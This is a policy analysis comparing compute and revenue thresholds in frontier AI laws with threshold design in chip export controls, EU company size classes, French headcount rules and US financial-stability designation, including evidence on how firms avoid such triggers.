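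The efficient developer can avoid the duties more simply by staying below the compute threshold, because every formula in the table requires the compute test to be met. If its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, it has neither the heavy duties nor the light ones under the three state laws, even with $20 billion in revenue. The Center for Data Innovation lists several ways to get a capable model without a large training run, including distillation, storing a model's parameters less precisely, and removing parts that contribute little.

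A developer that crosses the compute threshold once remains a frontier developer, even if it later trains only smaller models. This is because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier developer as one that *has trained* a frontier model, with no time limit. But some duties attach to the individual model. The federal safety framework, for example, must apply to "each frontier model", and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, whoever made it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed below the threshold, so Anthropic can be a large frontier developer while those models fall outside the definition that these duties depend on.

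### Calendar years and rolling months

A test based on the preceding calendar year's revenue fixes a developer's status for twelve months. Suppose a developer earns $499 million in 2026 and $6 billion in 2027. California treats it as a large developer only from 1 January 2028, though it probably passed $500 million in the first weeks of 2027. This delay matters little in most industries, but AI companies have multiplied their revenue within a year.

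The FRONTIER Act sums the last 36 months and repeats the test on the first day of every month. For an example, take a new developer that starts work in January 2026, trains a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, and has these accounts:

| Year | Spending per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $20 million | None |
| 2027 | $60 million | $2 million |
| 2028 | $100 million | $5 million |

The developer's total spending passes $1 billion in January 2028, and its total revenue passes $50 million in June. If the federal bill were already law, the developer would count as large from 1 July 2028 and would have 90 days to publish a framework. Under a calendar-year test of $1 billion in research spending, like the one in the Massachusetts amendment, the heavier status would start on 1 January 2029, because the developer spends $720 million on research in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028. In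 California the developer would stay in the light tier, because its 2028 revenue is $60 million.

The annual test is also easier to avoid through timing than the rolling test. A developer heading for $505 million of revenue can ship a large order in January instead of December and finish the year at $495 million. This keeps it out of the heavier tier for a full year, but raises its total for the next year. Under the rolling test, the same delay usually keeps it out for one month. Bunching spending into alternate years doesn't help either, since three years always include both high-spending and low-spending years.

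However, a long window can keep firms covered well after their spending stops. If a developer spends $100 million a month for ten months and then closes its AI division, its 36-month total stays at $1 billion for more than two years after the last payment. Provided its revenue also stayed above the floor, it would still have to maintain a framework and pay for audits of a programme that no longer exists. A shorter rolling period, such as twelve months tested monthly, would respond quickly both when spending rises and when it falls, but none of these laws uses one.

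### A power that works in one direction

The FRONTIER Act lets an under secretary in the Commerce Department raise but not lower the thresholds by regulation. The official must review them at least every two years and decide "whether an increase is warranted". Any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations.

In an all-of trigger, the power to raise thresholds can only narrow the law, because raising any one of them can only release firms. This is reasonable for the money thresholds, since inflation erodes the real value of $50 million. For compute it runs against the main trend, because a given capability takes fewer operations each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the law passes would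 take about 2.8 × 10^24 by the first two-year review.

The bill tells the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. But an official who concluded that the right figure was 10^25 could not adopt it. This limit stops an agency from extending its own reach to small firms and leaves the decision to regulate more companies with Congress. Congress moves slowly, however, and in August 2026 The Center Square reported that no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber.

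The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, while the states mostly rely on recommendations. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* would have the attorney general recommend changes every year, using much the same criteria as California's Department of Technology. Anthropic's framework proposes a yearly agency review and suggests that a capabilities test may eventually become necessary, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

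One-way adjustment would matter more if the federal bill displaced the state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the FRONTIER Act would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The retailer with one large model would then lose its heavier duties in California without gaining them under federal law, and no state could set a lower compute threshold if the federal one became too high.

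### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company said the draft represented the proposals in its June framework. The draft classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in American law.

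David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

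Sacks is right that training a model with 10^25 operations no longer marks out a leading company. At the chip price used above, $2 an hour, such a run costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. Kumar and Manning also forecast that a hundred or more models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Fine-tuning could bring in still more firms if a law with a 10^25 threshold copied California's rule that the count includes the original training run. A start-up that made small changes to a large open model might then pass the threshold with very little computing of its own.

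Anthropic's argument starts with the models that a higher threshold misses. The framework bases its figures on the company's understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. The December disclosure supports that choice, since some Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A 10^26 threshold therefore misses some of the best models, though lowering it to 10^25 would include many ordinary ones.

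The money test therefore has to determine which firms are covered, and the framework sets it high. A start-up whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations stays outside until it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In June The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counted only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta above these thresholds. Sacks's warning is more convincing for the longer run. As AI becomes part of most software, many established companies could earn $500 million from it while fine-tuning other firms' models. An agency could raise the revenue figure at its yearly review, or the law could stop counting the original training run against a firm that did not train the model.

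Safety advocates criticized the draft as too lenient on the firms it covered. It would let evaluators certify themselves and require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. Hashim reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. His concession did not concern the compute threshold.

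Scope is also unsettled under laws already in force. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover. The state's hardest practical problem may be a developer that files nothing, since it could be below the thresholds or ignoring the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to keep current filings on their ownership and business with a state agency. Officials can compare the developers that file, and so admit to being in scope, with those they would expect to file.

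## All-of triggers in chip export controls

US export controls on AI chips offer a four-year record of how companies react to an all-of trigger, while the state AI laws are too new to show how developers will. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, set numerical limits on the chips that companies may send to China without a licence. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, has repeatedly designed products to fit under those limits. The rules and the chips' specifications are public, so anyone can see which specification Nvidia changed.

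### The two criteria of October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip if

transfer rate ≥ 600 GB/s and processing power ≥ 4,800,

and the agency would normally refuse the licence. The transfer rate is how much data the chip can exchange each second with other chips, apart from its working memory. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, which sit idle while they wait for each other's results. Processing power is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Training-compute thresholds lack this weighting.

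The agency took both values from the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the transfer rate, so a software lock that slowed a fast chip would not have taken it outside the rule.

Nvidia knew about both criteria before the rule came out. In August 2022 the US government told it by letter that its A100 and H100 chips needed licences, and that any future chip roughly matching the A100 on both criteria would too. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, and the H800 followed in March 2023.

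| Chip | Processing power | Chip-to-chip link (GB/s) | Processing power per mm² | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The A800 and H800 kept all the processing power of the chips they replaced. The rule counted the transfer rate of every connection, including the one to the rest of the computer, which adds 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800. Their totals were 464 and 528 GB/s, both below the 600 GB/s threshold. The H800 therefore needed no licence, even though its processing power was more than three times the rule's threshold.

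Getting the H100 below 4,800 instead would have meant cutting its processing power by 70 percent, and processing power is most of what customers pay for. A slower link hurts only when chips exchange a lot of data, and good programmers can partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first rule, BIS had concluded that some uncovered chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

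If the rule had used "or" instead of "and", Nvidia would have had to cut both figures. But an any-of trigger would also have covered equipment the agency never meant to control, such as network switches, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. That is probably one reason the agency dropped the transfer rate from the test.

### Performance density

In October 2023 BIS removed the transfer rate from the test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around that one parameter. Removing it was enough to cover the A800 and H800, since both exceed 4,800 in processing power. BIS also added a criterion to stop buyers from getting around the test by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips that were as powerful in combination, as it explains in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

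The new criterion is performance density, which is processing power divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced processes. If *P* is processing power and *D* is density, the strictest class covers data-centre chips with

*P* ≥ 4,800, or (*P* ≥ 1,600 and *D* ≥ 5.92).

The H100 has a *P* of 15,832 on 814 mm² of silicon, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a *P* of 3,958. That is below 4,800, so under a test of processing power alone a customer could buy all four without a licence. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would cover it.

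The density test doesn't apply below a *P* of 1,600, so ten equal pieces, each with a *P* of 1,583, would escape the controls whatever their density. But the buyer would have to package, power and connect ten chips instead of one, and would lose time to traffic between them. The 1,600 floor therefore makes splitting much more expensive than a 4,800 floor would, but not impossible.

BIS added a second class for weaker chips:

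(2,400 ≤ *P* < 4,800 and 1.6 ≤ *D* < 5.92), or (*P* ≥ 1,600 and 3.2 ≤ *D* < 5.92).

An exporter could send these to China after notifying the agency and giving it a chance to object. Gaming chips below 4,800 fell outside both classes if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 5,285. Within weeks of the rule taking effect, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, which scored about 4,707.

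### The H20

The October 2023 thresholds almost determine the design of the best data-centre chip that Nvidia could still sell freely. A chip with a *P* of 2,400 or more avoids the controls only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 mm² of silicon. Chip factories can't print a single piece nearly that large, so *P* has to stay under 2,400. Just below that limit, density has to be under 3.2, which requires about 750 mm².

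The H20 has a *P* of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the limit. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 mm², so its density is 2.9. Nvidia made it by disabling most of the arithmetic units on a full-sized chip. Matching the processing power of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, with about 5,400 mm² of silicon. Chinese buyers gave up 85 percent of the H100's processing power per chip under the second rule, after giving up none under the first.

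However, neither rule's formula measured memory. The H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. To write one token of text, a chip has to read nearly all of a model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, so when the chip handles one request at a time, memory speed limits the H100 to about 48 tokens a second and the H20 to about 57. The H20 was very good at running models, though poor at training them. Its strength at running them mattered more once reasoning models became common, because they write thousands of tokens before they answer.

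In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20, and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its transfer rate or a combination of the two. The letter brought back transfer rate as a test, but a chip now had to match on only one of the two metrics to need a licence. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and orders. That summer the government agreed to license H20 sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

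### Conditions for the H200

The H200 has the H100's processing power and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, moved it and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if

*P* < 21,000 and memory bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s.

The H200 is under both limits, with a total processing performance of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. A chip that reaches either limit faces a presumption of denial, so strict treatment works as an any-of trigger. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, is over both limits, so slowing its memory alone would not avoid that presumption.

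The rule also makes it hard to design a chip specifically to qualify. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the shipments to American customers, so if Nvidia sold 400,000 units in the United States, it could send 200,000 to China. A product made only for China would have a quota of zero. The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country, whereas in 2022 BIS relied on the manufacturer's advertised specifications.

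Few sales have tested these conditions. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). Decisions by the two governments and Nvidia have mattered more than the test's numerical thresholds, so there is no evidence yet on whether the 2026 test resists redesign better than its predecessors.

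### From the chip to the data centre

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting them abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies a significant volume of computing. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high.

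The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing power of 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s. The total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without that aggregation rule, an operator could stay under the threshold by putting 700 chips in each of three buildings and connecting them. It can still stay under if the buildings actually work separately, but then it has to split up the customer's work. The firm already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

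Buying through a foreign subsidiary does not avoid the licence requirement. Since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the buyer itself is located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May. A separate 50 percent ownership rule covered the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

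### How far the lesson reaches

In 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chip to avoid the criterion that was cheaper to escape, as a comparison of escape costs predicts. The evidence is unusually clear because the A800 had exactly the same processing power as the A100 and appeared within weeks of the rule. But it comes from one company with a dominant product and billions of dollars at stake in one market, so it doesn't show how often smaller firms would do the same.

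BIS also benefited from acting quickly, replacing the failed criterion after twelve months. It issued the change as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has answered public comments, and justified the short notice by arguing that a long delay lets buyers stockpile. The FRONTIER Act's two-year reviews and 180-day delay would have kept the H800 on sale until about April 2025. BIS was slower with the H20, taking eighteen months because it first had to notice that memory, which it wasn't measuring, had become important.

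Thresholds in AI rules are easier to avoid than those in chip export controls, and the avoidance is harder to detect. Customers buy chips for their published specifications, so a maker that understated them would lose sales, and a laboratory can measure the real figures. Nvidia had to advertise the A800, which made it easy to spot. Customers don't buy models for their training compute, and most developers keep that number secret. Redesigning a chip also takes engineers and a production run, whereas a corporate group can move revenue between subsidiaries with a contract.

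A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know how powerful the finished product will be, and the designer has a reason to understate it. The agency handles this case differently by requiring factories to presume that certain advanced chips belong in the strictest class, unless one of a few approved routes shows otherwise. The November rule narrowed those routes for designers in countries that need a licence. A similar presumption for AI would treat a developer with a very large computing cluster as over the threshold until it produced records showing that it was not.

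## Two of three: company size classes

The October 2022 chip rule failed because Nvidia had to change only one of two figures. European company law uses a test that should be harder to avoid. A company's accounting duties depend on its balance sheet total (the book value of everything it owns), its net turnover and its average number of employees. It moves up a size class only when it exceeds the limits on two of these three figures for two years in a row.

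The test comes from the EU's Accounting Directive of 2013, whose opening chapter, *Scope, Definitions and Categories of Undertakings and Groups*, originally set the limits for a small company at €4 million of assets, €8 million of turnover and 50 employees. After the inflation of 2021 and 2022, *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2023/2775* (2023) raised the money limits by 25 percent, with some rounding, and left the staff limits unchanged. The new figures apply to financial years that begin in 2024 or later.

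| Class | Balance sheet total | Net turnover | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Up to €450,000 | Up to €900,000 | Up to 10 |
| Small | Up to €5 million (a country may choose up to €7.5 million) | Up to €10 million (or up to €15 million) | Up to 50 |
| Medium | Up to €25 million | Up to €50 million | Up to 250 |
| Large | Above | Above | Above |

Suppose a company in a country that uses the €5 million and €10 million limits has these accounts:

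| Year | Balance sheet | Turnover | Employees | "Small" limits exceeded | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €4.7 million | €9.4 million | 46 | 0 | Small |
| 2026 | €5.2 million | €10.9 million | 48 | 2 | Small |
| 2027 | €5.1 million | €9.6 million | 49 | 1 | Small |
| 2028 | €5.3 million | €9.9 million | 52 | 2 | Small |
| 2029 | €4.8 million | €10.7 million | 54 | 2 | Medium |
| 2030 | €4.9 million | €11.2 million | 50 | 1 | Medium |
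| 2031 | €4.9 million | €11.5 million | 49 | 1 | Small |

The good year in 2026 has no effect, because the company is back under two limits in 2027. It becomes medium in 2029, after two years in a row above two limits, though not the same two each year. Moving back down also takes two years.

### Bunching at the balance sheet limit

The step from small to medium matters most to companies. In Germany and the UK, for example, a small company could publish only a short balance sheet, while a medium one also had to publish an income statement and pay for an audit. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, examined whether companies held their size down to avoid these duties. They took accounts from 2003 to 2011 for private limited companies in 12 countries, about 37 million company-years, and kept the 503,666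 figures within 2 percent of a size limit. They then compared how often figures fell just below a limit with how often they fell just above it, depending on which duties began there.

Countries raised their limits at different times, which gave the study a good check on whether the limits caused the clustering. When the UK raised its balance sheet limit from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in 2009, the cluster of companies moved to the new limit and disappeared from the old one, which a preference for round numbers can't explain.

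Bernard and colleagues estimate that at least 8 percent of the companies that would have been just above a balance sheet limit shrank to avoid publishing an income statement, and about 4 percent to avoid an audit. The 8 percent is a share of all these companies, but under a two-of-three rule the balance sheet often doesn't decide a company's size class. About two thirds of the companies just above the limit still published no income statement, which suggests that they were not yet in the higher class. If only the other third had a reason to shrink, at least 24 percent of that third did. The companies that shrank gave up about 6.5 percent of their assets on average.

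Companies seem to have avoided the income statement mainly for secrecy, because it shows competitors how profitable they are. Limits that added only a cash flow statement produced no clear bunching. Bunching to avoid the income statement also appears only from 2007, when an EU directive required countries to make filings available electronically. Before that, competitors often had to visit a local registry to see them.

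Companies in different countries adjusted different criteria. The bunching in assets was strong in the UK and Germany, weaker in Spain and absent in Italy, where crossing the line added few duties. Spanish companies also held down their sales and German ones their staff numbers, while British companies did little of either. Assets were a sensible choice because they can be cheap to reduce. A British company with £2,982,000 of assets in 2006 could sell £182,000 of unpaid customer invoices to a finance company and use the cash to repay debts, which would bring its assets to exactly the £2.8 million limit. At the usual fee of 3 to 4 percent, this would cost £5,460 to £7,280, while paying overtime to avoid one extra hire would cost about £12,000. The test also uses assets on a single day, the balance sheet date, but sales over the whole year and average staff numbers for the year, so selling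 invoices in the week before that date is enough.

Part of the pattern may come from the data, though. In some countries every company publishes its total assets, but small companies don't have to publish their sales or staff numbers, so bunching in those two measures is hard to see.

By the earlier arithmetic, a group could also avoid a two-of-three rule by meeting each criterion in a separate company. Bernard and colleagues describe splitting a company as the most effective way to stay under the limits, because it reduces all three figures at once, but say it is relatively uncommon. For a German company near the limit, the one-off fees alone come to well over €20,000, and the company must then keep two sets of accounts. However, the researchers did not measure how often companies split, and their sample leaves out members of consolidated groups, for which splitting would be cheapest.

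### France's line at 50 employees

French labour law, by comparison, uses a single-metric trigger. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, share profits with its staff and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a sharp spike in the number of firms with 49 employees, followed by a drop at 50.

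They used this to estimate a cost. On a plot of the number of firms against firm size, with both scales logarithmic, the points normally fall close to a straight line. In France the line shifts downwards at about 50 employees, as if a tax on labour began there. They estimate this implicit tax at 2.3 percent of the wage bill, less a fixed 0.94 of one worker's pay. Reaching the threshold therefore costs a firm with 50 workers about a fifth of one worker's pay, and a firm with 100 workers about 1.4 times one worker's pay. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

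The spike was largely misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike disappeared. Firms with slightly more than 50 real employees often reported exactly 49. The share of firms understating their headcount jumped from about 50 percent to about 70 percent at the 50-employee threshold, a jump that honest mistakes would not produce.

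French firms could get away with understating their headcount because nobody enforced the true number. Tax inspectors did not use the headcount on the form, and the published figure was usually the only one a trade union could look up. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent where the *reported* headcount passed 49, but barely changed where the real one did. Garicano and colleagues had thought cheating was unlikely to matter, since workers are harder to hide than revenue. They also got similar costs from payroll data, because their estimate rests mainly on the shortage of firms at every size above 50. Even so, the French duties affect firms less than the spike suggests. A cost estimate that assumes full compliance is also hard to trust when many firms above the line did not comply.

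Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, extend the evidence to 2022 for France Stratégie, a government policy institute. In the 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees and 537 reported 50. The payroll data show no marked spike, but they contain about 4,400 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a straight line would predict. If all these firms had grown past 50, France would have had 15 percent more firms above the threshold in 2018. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest and acknowledge that something other than the threshold could cause it.

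The same study checked whether firms got round the headcount without shrinking. It found no rise near 50 in the share of firms joining or forming a group, in machinery per worker or in the use of trainees, who don't count towards the total. But the excess was 24 percent among subsidiaries and 13 percent among independent firms, which is some evidence of such workarounds. A French group would gain less from splitting than it seems, because a court or an agreement can combine several of its companies into one unit for counting staff.

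### Did two of three reduce avoidance?

The comparison supports two-of-three tests less clearly than the arithmetic does. At the French threshold, which uses one metric, actual headcounts hardly bunch at all. At the two-of-three threshold, a quarter or more of the companies with a reason to shrink their balance sheets seem to have done so. Misreporting is an unlikely explanation, because in most of continental Europe the same accounts feed into tax filings that the authorities audit, and false reporting can lead to prison in Germany. The difference is probably due to the metrics, since a company can sell invoices quickly but needs its workers all year.

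The two-of-three test reduced the number of companies with a reason to act, since exceeding one limit changes nothing. However, a company over exactly two limits only has to get back under whichever is easier, so avoidance shifted towards the balance sheet. No study has compared the same duties under both kinds of trigger, so it is unclear how much avoidance the extra criteria prevented. The evidence does suggest that drafters should worry less about *k* than about including a number that companies can change in a day.

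An unchecked criterion is just as bad. A company over the limits for turnover and staff could still be classed as small if it understated its headcount, as many French firms did, even if it reported its turnover honestly.

### What the waiting period adds

The two-year rule spares a company from hiring an auditor because of one unusually good year, but it also makes deliberate avoidance cheaper. A small company that would exceed the balance sheet and turnover limits every year can sell its invoices at the end of every second year, so that it never exceeds both limits twice in a row. In the British example, this lowers the average cost to between £2,730 and £3,640 a year. If the company fails to do this and becomes medium-sized, it has to stay under two limits for two years to become small again, so the incentive to act is strongest in the year after it first goes over.

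France went further with its PACTE law, whose threshold rules have applied since 2020. For certain duties, including profit-sharing, a firm now crosses a staff threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it, and one full calendar year below it resets the count. A firm could avoid those duties indefinitely by dropping to 49 employees one year in five.

If the threshold were holding firms back, such a long delay should have let some of them grow. But the estimated excess of firms between 30 and 49 employees did not shrink. It was 4,552 firms in 2019 and 4,792 in 2022. Perhaps owners look further ahead than five years, or care most about duties that the delay doesn't cover, or perhaps the excess has little to do with the threshold. The spike in the tax returns did get smaller. For every 100 firms reporting 48 or 49 employees, 39 reported 50 or 51 in 2016 and 52 did in 2022. Mikayelyan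 and colleagues suggest that the delay made owners less anxious about reporting honestly, or that firms began copying the official headcount that the social security agency has sent them since 2018.

A waiting period suits companies that grow by a few percent a year, but it would suit AI developers badly. If a developer's revenue jumped from $499 million in 2026 to $6 billion in 2027, a two-year rule would delay California's heavier duties by another year, to January 2029.

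### Sustainability reporting drops the test

In 2026 the EU abandoned two-of-three for one important set of duties. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires companies to publish information about their environmental and social effects, had covered large companies as the accounting rules define them. The law firm Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains that cumulative thresholds have replaced the "2-out-of-3" rule. A company now has to report only if

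turnover > €450 million and employees > 1,000.

The amending directive, available on EUR-Lex, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 February 2026. It is meant to reduce the burden on companies, according to its recitals, which cite a report on European competitiveness that called sustainability reporting a major source of that burden. Under the directive, companies that had to start reporting for 2024 but are now out of scope are exempt for 2025 and 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

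The change can only remove companies, because any company above both new limits was also above the old limits for turnover (€50 million) and staff (250), which was enough to meet the old test. JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* describes the narrowing as significant. Most of it comes from the higher limits, but requiring companies to exceed both also matters. A commodity trader with €5 billion of turnover and 400 employees is now exempt, and so is a cleaning company with 8,000 employees and €400 million of turnover. One benefit is that the balance sheet, the figure companies found easiest to adjust, no longer counts.

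It has become much easier for a company near the line to leave the scope. Under the old test, a company with €500 million of turnover, 1,050 employees and €400 million of assets would have had to give up most of its business to get below two limits. It can now leave by cutting its staff to 1,000, a fall of less than 5 percent, or by moving 50 jobs to a contractor. The first reports under the new scope are too recent to show whether companies do this. For companies from outside the EU, the Parliament's summary gives only turnover limits, €450 million in the Union and €200 million for their subsidiaries and branches there, so cutting staff would not help them.

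No current frontier AI law uses a k-of-n trigger, one that requires more than one criterion but fewer than all. The enacted state laws and the FRONTIER Act use all-of tests for their heavier duties, and the Massachusetts text uses a nested one. The EU AI Act comes closest, with seven criteria for designating a model, but it doesn't specify how many a model must meet.

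## Systemic importance: screens, scores and designation

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators also had to combine many criteria to decide which firms' failure would damage the whole financial system. The United States put non-bank firms through a numerical screen and then judged them case by case. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, instead scores every large bank and uses the score to set extra capital requirements.

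### The screen for non-banks

The Dodd–Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of American regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It can place a non-bank financial company, such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) set out a review in three stages. A company passed the first stage, and so faced a closer look, if it had at least $50 billion of total assets and met any one of these criteria:

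- $30 billion of outstanding credit default swaps on its own debt (contracts that pay out if the company defaults)
- $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities
- $20 billion of total debt
- assets of at least 15 times equity
- short-term debt of at least 10 percent of assets

This is the nested form "A and (B or C or D or E or F)". A company with just over $50 billion in assets could escape the test by selling a few of them, however risky the rest of its business was. A company with $500 billion could not realistically do that, so it would have had to stop meeting all of the other criteria.

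According to a law firm's summary in CCBJ, a journal for corporate lawyers, the Council counted an American company together with its subsidiaries worldwide, but counted only the US assets, liabilities and operations of a foreign company. An American group therefore could not lower its figures by splitting into subsidiaries, though a foreign group could lower its own by booking business outside the United States.

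The Council could still review companies below the screening thresholds. According to a legal note on Mondaq, it had in mind firms that disclose too little to be measured. Companies that met the thresholds went on to a second stage, in which the Council studied public and regulatory information, and a third, in which it asked the company for more. Designation required a two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's.

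### Four companies on the list, and how they left

The Council designated four companies, and all of them had several hundred billion dollars of assets.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after years of shrinking |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after selling most of its business |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, without comparable sales |
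| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court judgment |

In April 2015 the manufacturer General Electric announced that it would sell most of its lending arm, GE Capital. Blackstone and Wells Fargo bought property loans and real estate, a Canadian pension fund bought the business that lent to private equity deals, and Goldman Sachs took over the online deposits. General Electric also spun off the store-card lender Synchrony. GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and relied far less on short-term borrowing by the time the Council released it from designation.

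GE Capital was still several times larger than the $50 billion threshold, so the screen alone would have kept it in scope. Selling enough to get below $50 billion would have done little more for financial stability. The Council could take into account a real fall in risk that its own screen would have missed. Some of the risk had only moved to other owners, but a pension fund doesn't finance its loans with debt that it has to renew every few weeks. General Electric also had commercial reasons to return to manufacturing, so designation doesn't fully explain the sales.

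Prudential shed its designation without restructuring as GE Capital had. A Council with new members concluded that the company's failure would do less harm than their predecessors had thought.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set its designation aside. She found that the Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but had assumed MetLife's distress and looked only at the consequences. It had also failed to estimate the resulting losses properly and refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018.

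In January 2016, two months before the judgment, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its American retail life insurance and annuity business, partly because it expected designation to bring higher capital requirements than its competitors faced. It completed the spin-off, as Brighthouse Financial, in August 2017, although it was no longer designated by then. Either the business reasons were sufficient on their own, or the company feared losing the appeal. Brighthouse became a company with its own shareholders, so an aggregation rule based on common control would give no reason to combine it with MetLife.

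### Guidance that changes with the Council

The MetLife judgment shaped the Council's next guidance. In December 2019 the Council adopted an approach that starts with risky activities rather than particular firms, and it promised a cost-benefit analysis before any designation (regreport.info, *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more*, 2019). The new guidance also removed the numerical first stage. In November 2023, according to JD Supra's summary, the Council voted unanimously for another version, together with a framework listing the vulnerabilities that commonly lead to financial instability. That version dropped both the priority for activities and the cost-benefit requirement.

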